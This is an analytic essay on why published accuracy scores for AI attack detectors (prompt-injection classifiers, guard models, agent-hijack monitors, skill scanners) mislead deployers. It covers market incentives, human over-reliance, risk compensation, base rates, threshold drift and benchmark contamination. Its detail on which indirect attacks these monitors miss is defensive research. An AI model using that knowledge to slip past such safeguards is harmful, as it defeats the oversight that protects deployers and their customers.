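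In such a market, buyers rely on signals, a concept Grigg takes from the economist Michael Spence. Spence argued that employers can use a degree to identify able workers, even if the course taught them nothing, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. A high score on a familiar benchmark is a poor signal by this standard, because a weak detector can get one as easily as a strong one.

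Grigg expects buyers of silver bullets to copy each other. After a break-in, the bad publicity may cost a company more than the theft, and competitors will point to any precaution it lacked, so the safest course is to buy what the others buy. Once an industry settles on a standard set of products, a company has little reason to drop one that does not work or to try a better one alone.

Grigg offered this as a hypothesis and knew of no direct test. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a Forrester study in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That suggests buyers cannot judge quality, but the post acknowledges that the study provides no evidence about sellers.

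Both theories seem to partly describe detector vendors. A vendor knows whether it trained its product on examples resembling the benchmark, and buyers usually don't. But the vendor can't know how the product will do against attackers who haven't yet tried to evade it. If the problem were only lemons, making vendors disclose what they know would solve it. In a market for silver bullets, someone also has to attack the detector to learn what the vendor doesn't know.

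### Who chooses and who pays

A buyer who could measure quality might still choose badly if someone else bore the losses. Anderson illustrates this with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) adds the example of hospital record systems, which handled billing well for the administrators who specified them but protected patients' privacy poorly.

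The retailer pays for fraudulent refunds itself, so it has good reason to care about attacks the detector misses. It has less reason to care if an attacker gets the agent to reveal customers' addresses, since that mostly harms the customers.

Managers' incentives also differ from their company's. Anderson writes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when things go wrong, and that company lawyers praise this as "due diligence". This is one expert's account of corporate habits, and it does not show that a court would accept the purchase as a defense.

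A high score strengthens this kind of protection. If a detector that scored 99% fails, the manager who chose it can say that the best available evidence supported the choice. If a more candid vendor tested its product against adaptive attackers and published a detection rate of 80%, a manager who bought it would have to explain why the company accepted a product known to miss one attack in five. A cautious manager may therefore buy the detector with the inflated score instead, even without believing the score.

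### Why certification may not help

Having an expert body certify good products can fail as a remedy if the vendor pays for the certificate. Anderson compares two government schemes for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the older American one, the Orange Book, the government tested products it meant to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors hired commercial laboratories and could shop around for the one that would ask the fewest questions. A laboratory could in theory lose its license, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. A later section discusses who should pay for audits of detectors.

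Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured how well website certificates worked. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. Edelman compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software signed up at each site with a different email address to count the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on isolated machines to look for spyware.

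The comparison covered about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. An untrustworthy site was therefore more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become more wary. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

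The seal probably attracted untrustworthy sites rather than making sites worse. Sites with something to hide have more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behavior. Visitors who had learned to trust the seal when its members were reputable may have kept trusting it as the membership changed.

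TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate sites too harshly. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

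SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. But harsh ratings alone would not explain the higher rate of bad sites among certified sites, because SiteAdvisor also rated sites without the seal. Listing errors could explain the whole gap only if about 28 of the 50 bad certified sites were mistakes.

BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaint record, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the sample is too small to show that its sites were better than average. Its checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the program to new applicants. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* notes that certifiers earn a fee for each approval and nothing for a rejection. A body that certified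 AI detectors on those terms would face the same temptation to approve applicants, and vendors of weak detectors would be especially keen to apply.

### What can reveal quality

Markets can expose bad products through the guarantees, licensing and brand names that Akerlof lists, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Repeat business works only if customers notice the failures, and deployers notice false alarms more readily than misses. Repeat business may therefore reward vendors for setting thresholds so high that their detectors rarely flag anything.

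Frequent attacks make a security product's quality easier to see, as with Schneier's burglar alarms. Grigg contrasts Visa, which suffers millions of small frauds a year and survives comfortably, with Barings, a bank that a single breach destroyed. Refund fraud resembles Visa's problem, so a retailer that investigates its losses will learn within months whether its detector works.

Insurers have good reason to find out how well detectors work, since they pay for the failures, and some run laboratories that test equipment for their members. But they also need data on losses, and CyBOK (2024), a set of cybersecurity teaching materials, says that most firms do not disclose incidents unless the law requires it. Such laws can work, as Grigg shows with a California law that required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. After the data broker ChoicePoint revealed a large breach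 in 2005, its share price fell and a wave of similar admissions followed within a month. For such disclosures to help buyers of detectors, companies would also have to say which product missed the attack.

Public attack competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, may be the most promising of these remedies. Grigg recommends such payments because attackers know things that neither buyers nor sellers do. The payments also meet Spence's condition for a good signal, because a vendor that pays for every successful attack will pay far more if its detector is weak. An offer to refund customers' losses would work the same way. But the prizes must be large enough, or skilled attackers will save their best methods for real targets.

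### What a detector is worth

John Mueller and Mark Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, propose a simple test for security measures. It uses four quantities: the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that the measure removes, and its cost. Likelihood is usually the hardest to estimate, so they work backward to the number of attacks that would justify the cost:

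break-even number of attacks = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

US spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion a year after September 11, 2001. If the increase halved the risk, and an attack on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing cost $500 million, the extra spending would pay for itself only if there would otherwise have been 300 such attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart found that number implausible. They judged hardened cockpit doors worth the money. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism program, and they thought these measures reduced risk negligibly compared with the alternatives.

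By the same formula, a retailer that trusts an inflated score will underestimate how many attacks it takes for a detector to pay for itself. At $10,000 a month and $500 per fraud, a detector that really stopped 99% of attacks would break even at about 20 attacks a month. The weak detector stops only half, so it breaks even at 40. The strong one costs $10,000 a month more and stops another 40% of attacks, so the upgrade is worthwhile above 50 attacks a month. A retailer that doesn't know the true rates can repeat the calculation for a range of rates, as Mueller and Stewart do for risk reductions from 10% to 100%. It should also compare the detector with other measures, such as a lower refund limit.

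Some spending that fails this test may still be reasonable, because fear itself does economic damage. The attacks of September 11 caused perhaps $200 billion in losses, mostly indirect, as people stopped traveling and businesses closed. A measure that reassures people, as the hospital ankle tags reassured parents, can prevent some of that damage. Mueller and Stewart reply that not every attack causes widespread fear, and that officials who spend on calming the public may neglect measures that would save more lives.

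A detector can also be worth buying because it reduces liability. If a well-known detector lowers a retailer's expected legal costs by $15,000 a month, paying $10,000 for it makes business sense even if it stops no attacks. But that benefit belongs in a separate line of the budget, because it gives the retailer no reason to raise the agent's refund limit.

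## How a published accuracy figure changes what deployers do

A high published accuracy figure usually makes people follow a detector more often, but not always more than they should. In experiments the effect is moderate, and people often overrule an accurate detector when they would do better to follow it. Over-reliance becomes a serious problem when a detector performs much worse than its published figure and its users have no way of noticing. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals judging one case at a time, rather than organisations deciding what an AI system may do.

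### Experiments on stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an early experiment in which 1,994 people read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one partner would want to see the other again. After each prediction, participants saw a machine learning model's answer and could change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. The researchers had built four models for which these figures were true, but all four gave identical answers on the 40 dates, so any difference in behavior came from the figure alone.

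In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants told that a model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. Participants agreed with the model in about 75% of cases without a figure and about 80% with the highest figures. When they disagreed with the model, the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. Paying a bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference.

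Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. After that, the stated figure explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. Among them, the experiment then detected no greater reliance on the model in those who had read 90% than in those who had read 60%. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those who had read 90% still relied on the model more than those who had read 50%, even after equally bad feedback.

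A middling accuracy figure may not change how much people rely on a model. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people predicted the outcome of loan applications with a model's help, and telling them that it was 75% accurate did not change how much they relied on it. They got 52% of the cases right on average, while the model got 70% right, so most would have done better to copy it every time. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill. The result fits the speed-dating experiment, where only figures of 90% and above made people follow the model more, so it is weak evidence about how people would treat a detector advertised at 99%.

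*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 study of people trying to spot deception, reports a contrary result. Any statement about the machine's accuracy raised trust in it, even a claim of 50%, which is about as accurate as guessing on a yes-or-no question. Lowering the claim from 87% to 50% reduced trust only slightly. Some people may find any number reassuring, although the speed daters who read a 60% accuracy figure behaved much like those who read none.

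### When reliance does harm

People can follow a machine more and still be better off. According to Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a person defers to a machine if they believe it is more accurate than they are, and this makes their decisions worse only if it is actually less accurate. Suppose a fraud reviewer at the online retailer would catch 70% of attacks unaided, and defers to a detector that supposedly catches 99%. Deferring still helps if the detector really catches 80%, but it lets more fraud through if the detector catches only 50%.

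Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this idea on 545 people, who read transcripts of a television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants who did not know the worst AI's accuracy did worse with its help than they had alone. Those who learned its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the loss. The best AI helped people about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy.

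Participants had followed the bad AI because they expected it to be better than it was. An inflated accuracy figure would presumably create the same expectation, but the experiment did not test this because it used only true figures. It does show that publishing an accurate figure can keep people from relying on a weak tool.

People can also make a good detector's results worse. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate. People followed the more accurate one more often, but their final judgments had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone, so they would have done better to accept its verdicts.

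Participants also accepted the accurate detector's "truthful" verdicts more readily than its accusations. On a 100-point scale from lie to truth, they moved its accusations about 17 points toward truth, but its "truthful" verdicts only about 3 points toward lie. Reluctance to call somebody a liar may explain part of this difference, and a security analyst may not feel that reluctance about an email. But an analyst is also likely to scrutinize the cases a detector passes less closely, because many systems send only flagged cases to a person.

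Experiments on detectors of AI-made media are harder to find. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from one in which people judged whether a video was a deepfake, then saw a detector's estimate and could revise their answer. Everyone used the same detector, which was 78% accurate, so the data cannot show how a different published figure would have changed their behavior.

### Automation bias and silent misses

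Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the aid did not report it. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a laboratory study of a monitoring task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. A detector's misses can lead to errors of omission because an analyst who expects an alert for every attack has little reason to look when no alert appears.

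Visible false alarms can destroy trust in a detector. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a "crisis of trust" in detectors of AI-written text. In 2023 several news outlets reported that such detectors had labelled the US Constitution as AI-written. Developers later fixed the fault, but many people still distrust or avoid the detectors. Students will complain if they are falsely accused of cheating, but not if their AI-written essays pass. The speed daters adjusted their trust because the researchers told them how often the model was right. Deployers rarely get such a report on missed attacks, so a published miss rate can keep influencing them for years.

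### What is known about organisations

The experiments by Yin, He, Bhattacharya, Loconte and their colleagues tested more than 5,000 people recruited online, and no organisations. A company can hire specialists and run trials before it relies on a detector, so it should be harder to mislead than someone earning a few dollars for an online task. But it also has to stay within budget and keep up with competitors, and the manager who approves a detector may never see its output.

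In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, about the use of language models in their work. The participants came from 17 organisations, and six were managers or chief information security officers. They rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks that the interviewers put to them. Their greatest fear was that an analyst would believe a wrong answer and let an intrusion through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", meaning that missed attacks had replaced false alarms as the main worry.

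Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on human causes. Junior analysts trust the tool more than senior ones do, tired or hurried analysts use its answer as a shortcut, and people who share a decision with a machine feel less responsible for it. A manager described how reviews could disappear without anybody deciding to drop them. The tool works well, so someone skips a check, then skips it again, until the model makes more and more of the decisions.

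Many of the same people were still keen to adopt the tools, because they thought competitors and attackers would use them anyway. Nearly all of them proposed grounding the model's answers in retrieved documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. All 25 had already used language models, so they were probably more favorable to them than the profession as a whole. The study shows that security staff can recognize over-reliance and still accept the risk. But it did not cover published accuracy figures, and the drift the manager described could happen without one.

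Other evidence is a little closer to buying and deployment decisions. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between hypothetical models for predicting reoffending. The three properties that most influenced their choices were stated accuracy, the amount of training data and the source of the algorithm. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) observes that educational institutions are increasingly deploying AI-text detectors, whose vendors report high accuracy, although independent studies find substantial errors. The published scores may have encouraged institutions to adopt detectors, but so may worry about cheating and the lack of a better tool.

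In a clearer case, Anthropic used a detection rate to justify fewer human approvals by comparing its auto mode classifier with human testers. Such a comparison is more informative than a score alone, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the company would have done if the classifier had scored lower.

### Risk compensation

Even a detector that works as advertised may prevent less harm than its miss rate suggests, because the deployer can respond by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices required by law in US cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had offset almost the whole benefit by driving less carefully. Some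 of the data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

Later evidence does not support the claim that riskier behavior generally cancels out the whole benefit of a safety measure. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced US traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

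Deployers may compensate more than drivers do. A company often buys a detector so that its AI agent can do more without supervision, whereas few people buckle a seat belt in order to drive faster. A deployer may also pass much of the danger on to its customers, as Peltzman's drivers did to pedestrians, but drivers who take risks endanger themselves too. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this offset for AI detectors.

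### The exposure model

A simple model extends the earlier refund-limit arithmetic to the number of actions a deployer allows:

expected harm = *N* × *a* × *m* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of risky actions the deployer allows, *a* is the share of them that are attacks, *m* is the detector's true miss rate, and *L* is the loss from each successful attack. Without a detector every attack succeeds, so *m* is 1. Suppose the deployer allows *N*₀ actions without a detector and *N*₁ with one. If *a* and *L* stay the same, the detector reduces total harm only when

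*m* < *N*₀ ÷ *N*₁

Suppose a company without a detector lets its agent take 1,000 risky actions a day. It then buys a detector with a claimed miss rate of 1% and allows 50,000 risky actions a day. The break-even miss rate, at which as many attacks get through as before, is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%. The table uses an assumed attack rate of 1% of actions.

| | Actions a day | Attacks a day | Successful attacks a day |
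|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Detector with a true miss rate of 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Detector with a true miss rate of 2% | 50,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Detector with a true miss rate of 40% | 50,000 | 500 | 200 |

Suppose a deployer adds a detector with a published miss rate of 1% and, relying on that figure, expands the system's use until it faces 50 times as many attacks. If the figure is right, half as many attacks succeed as before. If the true miss rate is 40%, 20 times as many succeed, even though the detector still stops most attacks. A miss rate measured on old attacks could easily be this far below the rate against attackers who adapt.

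An inflated figure also makes the company misjudge whether the extra actions are profitable. If each successful attack costs $500, its expected loss per action is 5 cents at a miss rate of 1% and $2 at 40%. An action that earns $1 looks very profitable at the claimed rate but loses money at the actual rate.

The model also helps explain a paradox that Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report on telling real media from AI-made media. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, so misses by the most trusted detectors are likely to do the most damage. They argue this but did not measure it. They guess that good detectors could be about 95% accurate on undisguised output from known generators, but cite research in which attacks pushed some detectors' catch rates below 30%.

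Suppose two companies each allow 1,000 actions a day without a detector, then add one and expand until they expect the same harm as before. The first company allows 10,000 actions because its detector has a claimed miss rate of 10%. The second allows 100,000 because its detector has a claimed miss rate of 1%. If attackers then find a method that gets past both detectors 40% of the time, harm rises fourfold at the first company and fortyfold at the second. The second company suffers ten times as much harm because the lower claimed miss rate led it to allow ten times as many actions.

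The break-even rule assumes that attacks grow in proportion to the actions allowed. This is plausible if the company opens its agent to new groups of customers who are as likely to attack as the old ones. But if the additional traffic contains no attacks, the company still faces 10 a day, and even a detector that misses 40% reduces the successful ones from 10 to 4. An agent that handles more transactions may also attract professional criminals, and then the miss rate would have to be below 2%. A company that does not know which to expect can replace the numbers of actions in the rule with its best estimates of attacks before and after the expansion.

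The rule also assumes that nothing stopped attacks before the company installed the detector. If employees had been checking the 1,000 actions and catching half the attacks, only five a day would have succeeded, and the break-even miss rate would be 1%. A detector as accurate as claimed would leave the company no safer than before. The loss per attack may also change. If the company also raised the value of each action tenfold, making each successful attack ten times as costly, the break-even rate would fall to 0.1%.

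## How to read a published detector score

To use the break-even rule, a deployer needs to know what share of attacks the detector will miss in the deployer's own traffic. A published score measures how the detector did on test cases and at a threshold that someone else chose. How well the score carries over to the deployer's traffic depends on how common attacks are, where the test cases came from, what scores the detector gives to the attacks it misses, and how similar products do in actual use.

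### How common are attacks?

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 99 of the attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its flags are real attacks. Its accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% accuracy of a detector that flags nothing.

Researchers call the share of flags that are real attacks the precision. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, it is

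precision = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than the miss rate does. Catching every attack would barely change precision, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the flags real. The refund mailbox described earlier also had a false alarm rate of 1%, but nearly half of its flags were real because attacks made up 1% of the mail instead of 0.01%. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts and says it was still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

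Most tests use a far higher share of attacks than real traffic contains. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's activity for signs of hijacking. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. They also tested a detector of their own, which had a respectable AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be real. Its precision also depended on the harmless sessions, and was 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

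A detector's precision depends on the share of traffic that is attacks, so the same detector can have very different precision in different deployments. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench*, precision is 89% when attacks are 10% of traffic, 43% when they are 1%, and 7% when they are 0.1%.

Low precision can be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests, for example, that a callback before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, because attacks are more common among them. If a tenth of the retailer's emails ask for refunds and all the attacks are among these, scanning only that tenth would remove about 90% of the false alarms without missing any more attacks.

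### How false alarms change the threshold

If an analyst needs two minutes for each flag, the 10,098 daily flags in the first example would take 337 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. A smaller team will leave most flags unread, and some of the attacks the detector flagged will get through. If the detector blocks requests automatically, nobody has to read the flags, but 9,999 harmless requests fail every day and customers complain. Either way, the operator has a strong reason to raise the threshold.

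Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss many more attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that raising one detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its false alarm rate from 6.8% to 3.7% but increased its miss rate for indirect attacks (prompt injections in emails or other documents) from 33% to 47%. If a deployer makes such a change, the miss rate published for the original threshold no longer applies.

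Some detectors raise too many false alarms even at the threshold their developer supplies. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, at its default threshold. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, or about 30,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. *PromptShield* argues for comparing detectors at much lower false alarm rates, since few providers would accept that many.

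We have little direct evidence on how deployers move thresholds over time, but good evidence on a related practice. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) analysed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Among exclusions based on file paths, 64% would also exempt an attacker with no special privileges.

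Each exclusion was probably sensible when somebody added it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. But SigmaHQ's maintainers serve many organisations and don't work through one queue of alerts, so deployers may behave differently. Raising a threshold also affects every kind of attack at once, unlike adding an exclusion. A deployer that raises a threshold should measure the miss rate again at the new setting and set a date to review the change.

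### Where did the test cases come from?

Developers usually test a detector on cases from the same sources as its training data. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates the score. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained detectors to recognise attacks from the internal activity of a language model. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. When he instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912.

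The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 is large. Given pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, the detector ranks the harmless prompt higher in 4 of every 1,000 pairs at 0.996. At 0.912 it does so in 88 pairs, or 22 times as many. Detectors built on three other language models lost between 8 and 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a detector could often classify a prompt by recognising its dataset. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Dataset recognition is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy also dropped on datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the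 AUC.

He also ran three existing detectors on the same collection.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Indirect attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 85.8% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

The retailer's refund agent reads email from strangers, so the column on indirect attacks matters most for it. A retailer that read only the first column would choose LlamaGuard, which is very good at the job Meta designed it for but misses nearly three quarters of indirect attacks. The scores in the last row also depend heavily on how the judge's instructions are worded. With four other sets of instructions, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

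A detector can score much lower on new test cases. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Chance cannot explain this 57-point gap, because the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points. The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts, but that cannot explain the gap either, because the published totals imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts.

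Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training but could not prove it. He wrote the new prompts himself and may have chosen styles he expected to work. These prompts disguise harmful requests as business or research questions, which are probably harder to recognise than the blunt requests in many public collections. Whatever the cause, 91% was a poor guide to this kind of attack.

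He recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. By that measure, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best, losing only 6.5 points. But it caught just half of all harmful prompts and flagged a third of the harmless ones. A detector that guessed at random would lose nothing on new prompts, so a small drop means little unless the detector scored well to begin with.

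In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the largest drop. ProtectAI's second detector had a perfect F1 of 1.0 on one test and 0 on another that used unseen data. They attribute the difference to memorisation. The first test had 50 prompts, which a language model had generated and which partly overlapped with public data. Even if all 50 had been attacks, a perfect result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%. The second test had 200 prompts, half of them harmful. An F1 of 0 means the detector caught none of the 100 harmful prompts, so it almost certainly catches fewer than 4% of such prompts at that threshold.

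Neves and colleagues present the F1 of zero as the detector's best at any threshold. That cannot be right, because a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below the 0.71 of their own product, GuardNet. GuardNet's score also depends on its threshold. Its F1 on the 50-prompt test rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65.

The two tests also measured different things. The second consists of openly harmful requests, while ProtectAI's product looks for prompt injection. Fomin likewise found that the product flagged none of the harmful requests in his collection. But it also caught only 8% of indirect injections, which is a more serious failure because it is meant to detect injections.

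Deployers can also cause a distribution shift by giving an agent new tools. Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from a detector that had learned which sequences of tool calls were suspicious. With every tool unfamiliar, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. In another experiment, they trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on a second, and none did better than guessing. One of the five had an AUC of 0.999 on the first benchmark, largely because its attacks and harmless sessions came from different templates. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and fewer than 5% of the attacks. But a language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark reached an AUC of 0.93 on the second, so detectors can work on unfamiliar data.

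### Do missed attacks look uncertain?

Many detectors give each input a probability of being an attack. Having a person review the uncertain cases helps only if missed attacks tend to get middling scores. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this on one released detector from ProtectAI and two from Meta. He set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed across different types of attack. The miss rate varied from 1% to 97%, but on average the detectors gave the attacks they missed less than a 1% chance of being attacks.

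To keep false alarms at 1%, Biswas had to set the thresholds between 0.4% and 2.8%, so any missed attack necessarily scored below 2.8%. The share of attacks that scored that low is more informative. Even among direct attacks, the type he used to choose the thresholds, it was between 53% and 84%. A reviewer who looked at every email scoring between 30% and 70% would have found none of these missed attacks.

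A well-calibrated detector can still give attacks low scores. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% are attacks. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one of Meta's detectors had an average calibration error of 0.06, yet it gave the attacks an average score of about 9%. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.91. A detector that scored all 838 cases at 7% would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 7% of them are attacks, but it couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless documents.

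Biswas ran 210 indirect attacks on two small language models with no other defense. About 40% worked, and the attacks the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught.

Sometimes a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs well but has the wrong threshold. A language model that Biswas used as a judge had an AUC of 0.91 on one kind of indirect attack but missed 80% of those attacks. In a case like that, a deployer with some labelled examples from its own traffic could catch many more attacks by lowering the threshold.

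Privacy rules may prevent a deployer from getting those examples. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, that many services forbid staff to read customers' inputs, so nobody can count the detector's errors. They trained a second model on public data to predict whether a detector's decisions were correct. For one detector, which was right 58% of the time, the second model's predictions were right 84% of the time. The benefit varied widely between datasets, and for another detector the best-performing version helped on only 6 of 13. The second model had many errors to find, because the three detectors they studied missed 46% to 59% of attacks on average and had false alarm rates of 6% to 10%.

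### Detectors in skill marketplaces

Public marketplaces for agent skills give a rare view of detectors in use. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a task, such as summarising a spreadsheet. Anybody can publish one, and a malicious skill may steal passwords or run an attacker's program, so the marketplaces scan them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that marketplaces use and two others on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills.

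| Detector | Used by a marketplace | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Yes | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillspector, rules only | Yes | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | No | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub, one of the marketplaces, could truthfully advertise that its own rules had 100% precision in this test, even though they missed more than 90% of the malicious skills. The rules could still be useful for automatic blocking because they flagged no harmless skills, and ClawHub also runs skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard. Yang and colleagues conclude that current detectors provide "meaningful protection", and the table supports this conclusion for detectors that use a language model.

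Skill-vetter has the best balance in the table, but most of its warnings would still be false alarms in a real marketplace. An earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the tested rates, skill-vetter would catch 146 of them and wrongly flag about 6,200 harmless skills. The true share of false alarms may be lower, because the earlier study probably missed some malicious skills and some of the harmless test cases were chosen for looking suspicious. But in the public ClawHub audit reports collected for the paper, skillspector advised users not to install 45.8% of the skills. Users who see that warning on nearly half of the skills they look at will probably learn to ignore it.

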